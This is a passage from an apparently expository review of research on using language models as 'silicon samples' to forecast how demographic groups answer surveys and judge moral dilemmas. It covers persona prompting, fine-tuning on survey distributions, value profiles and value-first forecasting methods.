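Income shows the result most clearly. Real panelists earning $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. In the typical model's predictions, the difference was 51 points between people whose prompts gave these two incomes, but 2 points when the researchers grouped the same predictions by the panelists' real incomes. Across all the Pew differences, grouping by the profile in the prompt reproduced 36%, and grouping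 by the real attributes reproduced 12%. The regression reproduced 27% when grouped by the real attributes, so the eight answers contained information about the panelists that the language models didn't use.

Relying on the label is acceptable if the aim is to forecast a group. To predict what percentage of churchgoers would condemn the refusal, a model needs to link "churchgoer" to the right percentage. But relying on the label weakens a common check on silicon samples, which is whether they reproduce well-known differences between groups. A model can pass this check because it has learned that rich people own stocks, even if it can't predict how rich and poor people would judge a case that nobody has asked them about.

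More detail about a person does not reliably fix this. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins built from hundreds of a person's answers responded much like twins given only the person's demographics. When Wang and colleagues expanded the descriptions of ready-made fictional people from four attributes to nine, including exact age, occupation and city, the errors for the whole sample and for subgroups became larger than with no profile. Leaving out the attribute that defines a comparison also makes predictions worse. When the researchers dropped religion and four other fields from the profiles, the typical model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%.

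A demographic label can also change a model's answers where it makes no difference among people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic field at a time in the descriptions of simulated respondents and found that every field affected the models' answers, even where human answers did not support a difference. If a researcher adds a person's region to the prompt only to make the description realistic, the model's answer may change.

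Most of these tests use questions about attitudes, which seldom require anyone to give up one value for another. Jiseon Kim and colleagues (2025) tested such trade-offs more directly in *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* by having language models with different personas decide the experiment's crash dilemmas. The personas changed the models' choices more than the same attributes change people's, and political personas had the strongest influence. Awad and colleagues found that demographic effects on people's choices in these dilemmas are small, so even a moderate stereotype could lead a model to overstate them.

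### Why the models get groups wrong

One proposed cause is stereotypes in the training text. Language models learn from what people write, and much writing about conservatives or the elderly dwells on what supposedly sets them apart. Wang and colleagues have some evidence for this. In the national identity survey, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to say that American ancestry is important for being truly American, but six of the eleven models predicted the reverse. The regression, which learned only from survey answers, did not reverse any of the differences between these two groups, so the models' error must come from somewhere other than the respondents' answers. Associations in the training text are the obvious candidate, though nobody has yet traced this error to particular texts.

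A related explanation is that outsiders write much of the text about a group. A retired nurse writing about a family quarrel rarely states her age, religion and education. Those labels appear more often when others describe people like her. A prompt made of labels may therefore lead the model to imitate an outsider's description instead of the nurse. An outsider might well make the error over American ancestry. This would also explain Ratto's finding that models do worst for people with less education and lower incomes, who probably write a smaller share of the text. It explains the errors for Republicans less well, because Republicans write a great deal about their own opinions.

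Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests and give helpful answers, might narrow the range of opinion. Developers usually reward one good reply to each request, so the model may learn to commit to one answer where a population would divide. This training clearly can change what models predict about people, as the four OLMo variants' answers about whether people report crimes showed. But all the models in the main tests by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues had been instruction-tuned. Because those tests didn't include the same models before instruction tuning, they can't show how much of the error it causes.

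The narrow range is well documented. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that simulated respondents used too little of the answer scale and gave answers that were too consistent with one another, which extends Bisbee and colleagues' result for ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to models from 2026. As the example of groups A to D showed, too little variety within groups alone can enlarge some gaps between groups and erase others. It can't reverse the order of two groups whose averages are right, so the reversals between Catholics and atheists, and between people of Mexican and English origin, must have a different cause. The best available explanation is that the models learned wrong associations from text.

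Larger models may solve only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues found that the two Claude models and the larger Llama exaggerated the influence of demographics at least as much as the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and often more. But in each of the five model families that Wang and colleagues tested at two sizes, the larger model reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the differences in the Pew data. The best of their 14 models, which included GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5, reproduced about 60% of the differences, compared with 82% for the regression. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 are recent, but neither is its developer's most powerful model, so the strongest current models could do better.

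### Uses that survive these errors

Defenders of silicon samples can reasonably argue that many uses, such as piloting a questionnaire, don't depend on accurate gaps between groups. A researcher who has written up the brother's case could try it on a few hundred simulated people before paying real participants. The replies might show that the text leaves open whether the sibling had once promised to help, or that "it depends" is missing from the answer options. Such flaws are worth finding even if every percentage in the pilot is wrong, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* lists pretesting and early research design among the proposed uses, but warns that the results can't be equated with survey data because no real people were sampled or questioned.

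A pilot with a language model is less helpful for choosing between two versions of a question. Models' answers can change with the order and labelling of the options, so a difference in answers between the versions may be a quirk of the model. Testing on a few dozen real respondents would be a better check when the wording matters.

Silicon samples may also help researchers decide which experiments to run. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* acknowledges that language models have often correctly predicted the direction of an experiment's effect, though they overstate its size. If simulated people become much more critical of the sibling when the brother's career is at stake, a researcher has some reason to include that feature in a study of real people, which would still be needed to measure the size of the effect.

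The risks are greater when a decision depends on which group holds a view most strongly. Chen and colleagues calculated how often someone relying on the simulated answers would pick the wrong group, for instance as the audience for a campaign. This happened in 50 to 72% of cases, depending on the model and survey. For many of those decisions, assuming no difference between groups would have done less damage, because it would not have led anyone to target the wrong group.

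Organizations that already run surveys can test a model before relying on it. Wang and colleagues propose simulating answers to questions that real people have already answered, then counting how many group differences the model reproduces, misses and reverses, separately for each attribute and type of question. They also recommend repeating the test with randomly swapped profiles and comparing the results with those of a regression trained on the same data. This could show, for example, that a model is adequate for comparing income groups on savings but not for comparing Catholics and atheists on the duties of government. A model that passes could still fail on new questions, where Wang and colleagues expect earlier answers to be less informative, leaving the model more dependent on the demographic label.

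## Models trained on survey answers, and how far they carry to new groups and questions

Persona prompting relies on what a language model has learned about a group from text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on real survey answers, so that it can link a label such as "churchgoer" to what churchgoers told pollsters. This usually brings its predictions closer to the actual share of each group that chose each answer. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from learning about particular groups and how much from learning how people in general answer surveys.

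### One training step

Each training example has a group description, a question and the share of the group that gave each answer. Take the invented figures for people over 60, of whom 45% find the sibling's refusal acceptable and 55% find it wrong. Suppose the model reads the description and the case, then gives "acceptable" a probability of 0.70 and "wrong" 0.30. The training program sums up the mismatch in one number, the loss. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

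KL divergence = sum over answers of real share × ln(real share / predicted share)

For this prediction, it is

0.45 × ln(0.45/0.70) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.30) = −0.20 + 0.33 = 0.13

The program works out how a small change in each of the model's internal numbers would affect the loss, and nudges them all in the direction that lowers it. If the model now predicts 0.60 and 0.40, the loss is

0.45 × ln(0.45/0.60) + 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.40) = −0.13 + 0.18 = 0.05

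The loss reaches zero only at 0.45 and 0.55. In practice, the program averages the loss over a batch of perhaps 256 examples before each adjustment to the model's numbers. To save computing power, researchers often leave the original numbers unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

The KL divergence heavily penalises a model that nearly rules out a common answer. A prediction of 0.01 and 0.99 has a loss of about 1.4, ten times that of the first prediction. This penalty counteracts the tendency of prompted models to predict that groups are almost unanimous.

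Training on only each group's most common answer can exaggerate the differences between groups. Suppose 55% of people over 60 find the refusal wrong and 45% find it acceptable, while 70% of people under 30 find it acceptable. The training targets become 100% "wrong" for the older group and 100% "acceptable" for the younger one, so the loss keeps falling as the model moves past the real shares, and the predicted gap grows from 25 points towards 100. Training on every individual's answer avoids this because the minority answers also count, so the loss is lowest when the predictions match the real shares.

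Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, using Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's predictions and the real answers was 0.173 without fine-tuning and 0.163 after fine-tuning on the most common answers. Fine-tuning on whole distributions reduced it to 0.106, and fine-tuning on data that repeated each answer in proportion to its frequency did almost as well.

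### Three tests on held-out data

Suh and colleagues built a dataset called SubPOP from 3,229 questions in the Pew Research Center's US panel surveys. They trained four models from 2023 and 2024 to predict the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Hindus and people earning under $30,000. They then tested the models on about 500 contentious questions from other Pew surveys and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

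In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained seven models of up to 32 billion parameters on the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, using 150 questions in 46 countries. They held out eight African countries, a set of medium-income countries, and a block of later questions that were mostly about politics. They then tested the models on new countries, new questions, and both at once.

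In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 Americans in 210 experiments. In a typical experiment, participants read one of several texts and then answered questions, for example about the other political party. The researchers trained two models on individual answers from 170 experiments and tested them on the other 40.

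| Test | Model | Guessing all answers equally | Before training | After training | Resample of the real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues, new Pew questions | Llama 3 70B | 0.178 | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Suh and colleagues, General Social Survey | Llama 3 70B | 0.208 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| Cao and colleagues, average of five tests | Llama 3 8B Instruct | | 0.136 | 0.067 | |
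| Kolluri and colleagues, new experiments | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.203 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

All figures are Wasserstein distances, but the rows aren't comparable because the questions differ. The last column gives the estimated sampling noise. Where that estimate exists, training removed between two fifths and two thirds of the error beyond the noise. On a two-option question, a distance of 0.094 still means the predicted share is off by 9.4 percentage points.

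The trained Qwen model matched the answer distributions better but was worse at predicting individuals. Its accuracy, which measures how close its guesses came on each answer scale, fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Matching a group's distribution can lower individual accuracy. In a group that splits 70 to 30, guessing the majority answer for everyone is right 70% of the time, while drawing answers at random in the correct proportions is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Training the model to prefer each participant's answer to that of someone with different demographics raised accuracy to 74.0% but left the distance at 0.181.

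Training for accuracy on individuals can therefore damage a group forecast. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions from 12 countries and tested them on six others. The most accurate was a version of Tulu 3 70B, a model based on Llama 3.1, trained with the same kind of preference method. Training raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9%, compared with 52.6% for always giving each question's most common answer. But the standard deviation of its answers was only half that of the human answers, and only 11% of the human figure for Nigeria. On whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it predicted "never" for all 1,544 simulated respondents. The real average in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

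Ziaei's main results use one best guess per person, which would narrow the spread of answers even if the model's probabilities were correct. But sampling answers at random from those probabilities barely widened the spread, so the probabilities were also too concentrated. Ziaei didn't train any models on whole distributions, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to models trained that way.

These studies also provide some of the missing evidence on instruction tuning, because they include models from before and after it. On the new Pew questions, without survey training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B had a distance of 0.308, much worse than guessing all answers equally, while the original version had 0.173. According to Suh and colleagues, the chat version put most of its probability on a single option such as "A". Ziaei found that the answers of Llama 3.1 70B varied more than human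 answers before instruction tuning (1.22 times the human spread) and much less after it (0.59 times). In Suh and colleagues' test, survey training removed most of the chat version's disadvantage, reducing its distance to 0.109 on the Pew questions. On the General Social Survey, its distance was still larger than the original version's (0.148 against 0.121).

### How much of the gain concerns the group

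Cao and colleagues replaced the country in each prompt with another one at random. They scored how similar the model's predictions were to the real distributions of survey answers, with 1 for a perfect match. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.613 before training and 0.823 after it. The trained model still scored 0.786 with the wrong country in the prompt, so about four fifths of the gain did not depend on the prompt naming the right country. In the other six models, the proportion ranged from about half to nine tenths.

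Wang and colleagues got a similar result for prompting in their experiment with strangers' profiles. A model can learn that few people choose "strongly disagree" on a given kind of question, which improves its predictions for every group but not its estimates of the gaps between groups. Even after training, Cao and colleagues' models gave answers that varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

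The order of the answer options mattered about as much as the country. When the researchers shuffled the options, the same trained model's average score fell to 0.782. Part of this drop may have come from scrambling scales that normally run from one extreme to the other.

### New people from a known group

The easiest kind of transfer is predicting how more people will answer a question that others in their group have already answered. Kolluri and colleagues trained models on some of the participants in each experiment and tested them on others. Most of the improvement came from the first 10% of participants. Training on that 10% with the preference method raised accuracy on individuals from 71% to 75%.

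A pilot sample of 10% of participants may already be enough to forecast a group's answers. The experiments averaged about 1,900 participants, so the pilot would have about 190 people, and their answers would typically estimate a share to within 3 percentage points. A language model could still help with small subgroups, where a pilot has few respondents. But partial pooling could also help there, as could the demographic lookup that Chen and colleagues used, which falls back on a broader group when the exact combination of attributes is too rare. The published comparison includes neither method, so it's unclear whether a language model would improve on them.

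### New groups

Suh and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on data from 22 groups and tested it on 23 others. For the new groups, training closed an average of 43% of the gap between the untrained model's error and the sampling noise, compared with 47% for the groups in the training data. The training data included no age groups, yet training closed 38% to 55% of the gap for the four age groups tested. Predictions improved least for Orthodox Christians (30%) and people of "other" race (28%).

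Most of these groups had new labels but overlapped with or resembled groups in the training data. A 70-year-old Protestant man from the South, for example, had already contributed to the training figures for men, Protestants and Southerners, although for different questions. "Very conservative" is next to "conservative" on the same scale, and postgraduates are much like other graduates. American groups also share many opinions, so a model that only became better at predicting Americans in general would improve on all of them.

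To test for this, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. Real groups' answers differ more the further apart the groups are in education. Unlike the untrained model, the trained model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education, even though it had trained on only two of them. This is good evidence that the trained model uses the group label. But the main results don't compare the model with the overall-average baseline, which predicts the same answer for every group.

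The African countries in Cao and colleagues' test were more clearly new, since the training data included no country from that continent. Training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score for these countries from 0.650 to 0.881 on questions from the training set. With the wrong country in the prompt, the trained model scored 0.826. The training data included answers to the same questions from 46 other countries, and about three quarters of the gain didn't depend on naming the right country.

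None of the three 2025 studies tested a group that had no members in the training data and whose values differ greatly from those of every group the models were trained on, such as a small closed religious community. Suh and colleagues also did not establish how well their models would handle combinations of attributes, such as young Catholic women with low incomes.

### New questions

The Llama and Vicuna models that Cao and colleagues tested did worse on new questions than on new countries. Llama 3 8B Instruct had similarity scores of 0.881 and 0.890 on familiar questions in the two sets of new countries. On new questions, it scored 0.777 in familiar countries and about the same in new ones. Three models based on Qwen did consistently worse on new questions when measured by Wasserstein distance, but not when measured by similarity score.

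Training also helped more on some subjects than on others. In Suh and colleagues' test, it reduced the three smaller models' error by 54 to 67% on a survey about trust in science, but by only 24 to 30% on a survey about guns. The training data included a survey on Covid, scientists and religion but none with guns as its main topic, which may explain part of the difference.

Kolluri and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on new questions and new texts within the same experiment. When the model had trained on some of an experiment's questions and had to predict the others, its distance from people's answers fell from 0.224 to 0.125. When the question was familiar and only the text that participants had read was new, the distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077, less than the estimated sampling noise of 0.090. This second result is less impressive than it looks because the comparison doesn't include copying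 the answers from the familiar conditions, which would do almost as well if the different texts change people's answers by only a few points.

A forecaster who can interview a few people can do better than rely on transfer alone. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) describes training the model further on a small set of answers to the new question. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), this method reduced the real data needed by 53 to 69%.

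The forecaster can also correct the model's output afterwards. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) recommends combining this correction with prompting or fine-tuning. Suppose a model predicts that 57% of people over 60 would condemn the sibling. The forecaster interviews 100 of them and finds that 48% do, while the model's average prediction for those same 100 people was 56%. Subtracting the 8-point error gives a corrected estimate of 49%. With so few interviews, the correction is uncertain by several points, and the corrected estimate improves on the plain survey result only if the model's predictions tend to be higher for people who do condemn the sibling.

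### Later years

None of these tests shows that a trained model can forecast a group's future answers. Of the 14 Pew surveys that Suh and colleagues used for testing, 12 are older than all of the training data. The other two, and the General Social Survey questions from 2022, fall within the period the training data covers.

The closest evidence comes from Kim and Lee's *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), which used General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2021 to fill in answers for years in which the survey had not asked a question. Their system used a language model to represent the meaning of each question, and learned a separate set of numbers for each respondent and each year. It predicted missing years well, ranking a person who agreed with a statement above one who didn't 86% of the time, according to the figure Ziaei quotes. Its performance was modest on questions the survey had never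 asked.

Filling in a missing year is easier than forecasting, because the system has answers to other questions from that year and often answers to the same question from earlier and later years. For a future year, it would have no answers from which to learn that year's numbers. A proper test of forecasting would train a model only on surveys before a certain date, then compare its predictions with surveys from several years later. The underlying language model would also have to predate those later surveys, since its training data might otherwise include reports of their results.

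### From attitudes to dilemmas

The training data, like the tests of persona prompting, contain mostly attitude questions and few value trade-offs. Cao and colleagues' data included 35 questions on religious and ethical values, but they were used only to monitor training, not in the final test. Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to general value questionnaires barely predicted which value they put first in a particular situation, so a model's accuracy in predicting attitudes is weak evidence that it can predict how people resolve dilemmas.

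In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned survey answers into dilemmas. They started from a values survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries and kept only questions about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. The first release covers 20 countries, with 100 people from each, chosen to match that country's population by sex, age and education.

A language model received each person's demographics and their answers to one group of related questions at a time. For each group, it wrote five everyday requests for advice, each with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that did not. In one request, a Zimbabwean asks whether it is acceptable to stay and care for elderly parents instead of serving in the military. This produced about 500,000 examples for training a model to prefer the fitting reply.

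Agarwal and colleagues used 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe to check whether this process had erased differences between people. A simple statistical model could identify a person's country 89.4% of the time from their original survey answers and 78.0% of the time from the generated replies, compared with 20% for guessing. So the replies kept much of the difference between countries, although some of the signal could come from local details instead of values. The researchers tried to cancel out such details by subtracting each rejected reply's numerical representation from that of the preferred reply.

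To check differences within countries, they measured how far apart each pair of people from the same country was, before and after the conversion. The two distributions of distances were nearly the same, differing by about 5% of the average distance. However, they had first divided each set of distances by its own overall average, so this check could not detect a conversion that shrank all the differences between people by the same proportion. In a manual check of 50 examples, 98% were faithful to the person's survey answers.

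They then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, for each of the five countries and tested it on 900 workplace and social dilemmas. In one, the choice is whether to compete with close colleagues for a senior job. Another language model scored the replies on nine cultural dimensions, such as how strongly they favoured individual achievement. Training brought these scores 16 to 28% closer to the countries' scores in GLOBE, an earlier study of middle managers.

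The differences between countries mostly disappeared during training, even though the data still contained them. The five trained models differed from one another only 18% as much as the countries did. Training only on the preferred replies raised that figure to as much as 30%. The test compared average cultural scores, not the shares of people who would choose each option, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on survey answers could predict what percentage of Indians or Brazilians would excuse the sibling.

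## Predicting the values people will invoke before the verdict

A model trained on survey answers predicts a group's verdict on a case directly, so nobody can see which values produced the prediction. Some researchers instead estimate which values the case involves and whether each one supports or opposes the act, then how people rank those values, and finally what verdict they will reach.

For the brother's fees, such a forecast might look like this:

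| Value a person puts first (invented figures) | Share of people over 60 | Share of people under 30 | How many of them call the refusal wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to the brother | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The children's security | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Freedom to spend one's own money | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

group's share = sum of (share who put the value first × share of those people who call the refusal wrong)

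This gives 0.48 + 0.045 + 0.025, or 55%, for people over 60 and 30% for people under 30. The 25-point gap comes entirely from their different priorities, and anyone who doubts the forecast can identify which number they disagree with.

The last column assumes that old and young people with the same top priority judge alike, which would be false if only old people expected the state to pay for the children's education. People can also use the same value to support opposite verdicts. On the forum, people cited concern for the children both for and against refusing. The priorities also have to be estimated separately for each kind of case, because general questionnaires barely predict them.

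### Listing the values in play

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built a tool for the first step, identifying the values at stake. They started from 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi, an online demo of a model that makes moral judgements. GPT-4 listed the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation, about seven on average, and marked whether each supports the act, opposes it or could do either. For example, if someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it.

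The researchers then trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on these lists. Given a situation and a value, it outputs the probability that the value is relevant and the probabilities that it supports or opposes the act. The outputs change with the details of the situation. For "Leticia kisses Marco", consent could support or oppose the act. If the description adds that Marco doesn't agree, consent opposes it. If it adds that Marco is sick, health becomes relevant.

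Three people reviewed each entry in a tenth of GPT-4's lists. They unanimously rated 91% of the entries as good and unanimously accepted the direction of 87%. Kaleido's relevance scores matched people's judgments less well. Its examples of irrelevant values were ones GPT-4 had listed for other situations, so its score mostly measures whether GPT-4 would have mentioned the value. When 18 people judged the relevance of each of 700 entries, the score's correlation with the share who found an entry relevant was only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on the size of the model. The score therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in that share.

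Sorensen and colleagues also showed some of GPT-4's entries to 613 Americans from varied backgrounds. The participants agreed with the entries 81% of the time. They said a perspective was missing 30% of the time, though many did not say which. The researchers found no differences between demographic groups that held up after correcting for the number of tests. But this is weak evidence that groups weigh values alike, because almost everyone could agree that loyalty matters when a brother asks for money and still disagree about how much it matters compared with other values.

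Kaleido can turn its list into a verdict by multiplying each value's direction by its relevance and adding up the results. Everyone gets the same verdict, because the relevance scores do not depend on who is judging. To forecast the views of people over 60, someone would have to replace those scores with the weights they give each value.

The list can help identify cases on which people will disagree. Situations whose listed values conflicted were more likely to be labeled ambiguous or controversial in other datasets.

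### Written profiles of a person's values

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to capture how individuals differ. A language model uses some of a person's past answers to write a profile, a short list of values or beliefs that might explain those answers, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model predicts the person's other answers from this profile alone. The researchers trained the second model, Gemma 2 9B, on half of the people in each dataset and tested it on the other half. The best profiles came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which, like Gemma 2 9B, dates from 2024.

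| Answers predicted correctly | Nothing about the person | All demographics | Written profile | The past answers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinion survey | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% |
| Ratings of hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% |
| Ratings of toxic conversations | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% |

For hate speech and toxicity, demographics were almost useless as predictors, while the profiles improved accuracy by about four points. On the opinion survey, demographics did slightly better than the profiles, but most of their advantage came from political ideology. Ideology alone gave 59.2% accuracy, compared with 52.5% or less for race, education, income or sex. Calling oneself a conservative is arguably a summary of one's values, so this result is weak evidence for the predictive value of ordinary demographics such as race or income.

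The profiles kept roughly three quarters of the useful information in the past answers. Some of the loss is probably unavoidable, because different values can explain the same answers. Someone who excuses the sibling may care most about the children or about financial freedom, and the model that writes the profile has to guess which. The two explanations could lead to different predictions if the brother asked for a spare room instead of money.

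Sorensen and colleagues point out that a forecaster could predict a group's answer distribution by averaging the predictions for its members, but their main results concern individuals. They also sorted people into clusters that shared a profile. On the opinion survey, four such clusters predicted answers slightly better than grouping people by ideology (60.1% against 59.2%). In the toxicity data, the members of every recorded demographic group were spread across clusters, so a researcher forecasting an age group's ratings would first have to find out how many of its members belong to each cluster.

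*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that describing people by their values led to smaller errors than describing them by age, gender, education or nationality. Adding nationality to the value descriptions helped only modestly. People's demographics are also hard to infer from their values. When a model in *ExpertIVS* guessed demographic details from accounts of people's values, its accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in Britain.

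However, stating a value in a prompt can affect a language model's answers far more than holding that value affects a person's. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated people, each from the attributes and values of one real participant in the European Social Survey. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, answered 15 attitude questions as these people. The descriptions accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the participants' own. Values made up about a third of this explained variation for the participants, but more than half for Gemini and about seven tenths for GPT-5-mini. These figures imply that values accounted for roughly five times as much variation in the models' answers as in people's.

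A model given a description of someone who prizes family loyalty would therefore probably predict far too consistently that this person would condemn the sibling. Training on real answers seems to reduce this problem. Sorensen and colleagues' trained model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely were correct about 70% of the time.

### Errors grow where people disagree

Russo and colleagues tested forecasts of verdicts and values together, on the dataset that includes the case of the brother's fees. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 from a section of Reddit where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models might have memorised such posts, and they tend to side with the narrator. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each case neutrally and kept only the 7.2% that it never recognised as resembling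 the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements, about 32 per dilemma, with a written reason for each judgement.

The commenters judged the original posts, while the models judged retellings of them. Readers of the two versions largely agreed (86 to 92%) on facts such as who was telling the story and which act was in dispute. That check did not compare their verdicts, so differences in wording could account for some of the models' errors.

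The ten models, mostly from 2024, included GPT-4o-mini, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The error is the difference between the percentage of people who found the act acceptable and the percentage of model answers that were "acceptable". It averaged about 25 percentage points for the best single models (an appendix gives 23 for o1) and 22 for a panel that drew its answers from all the models. Giving the models an age and gender typical of the forum's users did not help.

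These errors are large. The researchers chose equal numbers of dilemmas at every level of agreement, from nearly even splits to near-unanimity, so predicting a 50:50 split every time would also have given an average error of about 25 points. The best single models barely improved on that, and the panel did only slightly better.

Errors were small where over 90% of people agreed, but where people were almost evenly split, errors rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the panel. In those cases even the best models often gave one verdict nearly every time. An overconfident prediction of unanimity is off by only 5 points when 95% of people agree, but by 45 points when 55% do, even if the model picks the right side.

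Models also pick the wrong side more often when people agree less. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models with ten human annotators per scenario. When eight of the ten preferred the same action, large and commercial models chose it in only about 80 to 85% of scenarios, and models with under 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance. A forecaster should therefore trust a model least on contested questions, where forecasts are usually most useful.

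Russo and colleagues then compared the values in human and model explanations. They used Kaleido to extract value expressions and grouped the 3,783 different expressions into 60 values with the help of another model and five human reviewers. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values. But the models' top ten made up 81.6% of all value mentions in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. People brought up inclusivity, communication and child welfare relatively more often.

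### Drawing values at random

To widen the models' range of reasons, Russo and colleagues devised a method they call Dynamic Moral Profiling. It starts from the share of human mentions that each of the 60 values receives across the whole dataset. Values matter more in some topics than in others, so the method also estimates a set of shares for each topic, using a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1. In symbols,

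topic's shares ~ Dirichlet(α × overall shares)

where "~" means "drawn from" and α controls how closely a topic follows the overall pattern. A value with overall share g has an average share of g across topics, with a standard deviation of

√(g × (1 − g) / (α + 1))

Autonomy, with an overall share of 5.5%, would typically vary by about 7 points between topics if α is 10, but by only 3 if α is 50. (A share can't fall below zero, so with α at 10 most topics would have little autonomy and a few would have a lot.)

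For each dilemma, the method draws value profiles from the topic's shares, matching the number of human judgements. One profile for the brother's fees might give family a weight of 0.5, autonomy 0.3 and child welfare 0.2, while another might give justice the most weight. The researchers give the model one profile at a time, tell it to judge entirely by those weights, and count its verdicts. The profiles contain no information about how people judged the dilemma.

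The average error fell from 22 points for the panel to 8, a 64.3% improvement according to the paper. The ten values the models mentioned most often made up 51.3% of their mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles based on the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as care and loyalty, brought no improvement, so giving the model just any moral profile was not enough.

A fairer estimate of the method's accuracy comes from 300 further dilemmas that were not used to build the list of values. On these, the error fell from 24 points to 11. The main result may be partly due to the choice of α, since the error was 8 points with α at 10, but 13.7 at 5 and 11.6 at 20. The paper does not describe a separate set of dilemmas for choosing α.

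The most striking result, a reported drop in error from 31 points to 5 on the most divided dilemmas, is also the least convincing. Always predicting an even split would do as well there, because the larger side has only 50 to 60% of the judgements. Five points is also slightly lower than this method should produce. With about 32 separate answers per dilemma, a model whose underlying probabilities were exactly right would still miss by around 7 points by chance, unless the researchers averaged its answers over repeated runs. The improvement over all dilemmas is better evidence, since always predicting an even split would be badly wrong where people agree.

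### Readable reasons and ambiguous words

Predicting values first is useful mainly because people can inspect and correct the result. If a profile lists family loyalty as a woman's highest value, she can dispute that more easily than she could dispute a model's internal numbers. The approach also relies less on demographic labels, which Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini found can worsen predictions for minority groups (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026).

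But people may understand the same value word differently. One of the 60 values is "family", which in the brother's case could refer to the brother or to the children. These readings favour opposite verdicts, and the input "family: 0.5" doesn't show a model which one is meant. *Whose Values?* (2025) asked people which of 19 values social media posts expressed. On average, one person's ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the consensus of the others. For eight of the values, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post. Demographics are unlikely to resolve the ambiguity, since *Taking a SEAT* (2025) concluded that no single demographic indicator is enough to predict how someone interprets values.

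People may have chosen their reasons after reaching a verdict, as they may have with the situated rankings. Russo and colleagues warn that a language model could similarly keep its original verdict and merely use the values it received to justify it. This can't have happened every time, because the shares of verdicts changed, but their results don't show that the values caused the human verdicts. Value profiles have passed a harder test on this point, since they predicted answers that weren't used to write them.

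As *Agreement Is Not Alignment* showed, matching people's verdicts does not guarantee matching their reasons, so researchers need to check the predicted values separately.

The largest obstacle to forecasting by group is that the Reddit commenters don't represent any population. They are English-speaking, mostly reflect Western norms, and chose to comment on strangers' quarrels. Only some state their age or gender, and the researchers declined on ethical grounds to infer anyone's religion or culture. The researchers' profiles therefore vary by topic but not by group, and don't show how devout people or pensioners would weigh the brother's request.

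A representative survey could supply those weights by asking people of known age, religion and income which values guided them. But the pollster could also ask the same people for their verdicts, so asking about values is worthwhile only if the weights also apply to cases that nobody has been asked about. The 300 additional dilemmas offer some evidence that they do, but only for new disputes judged on the same forum.

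## Prediction across countries and cultures

Researchers have put the same moral dilemmas to people in dozens of countries, so forecasts for countries are easier to check than forecasts for most other groups. Countries tend to rank acts in the same order but differ in how many people accept each one, so a forecaster has to get both the order and the acceptance rates right.

### What varies among people

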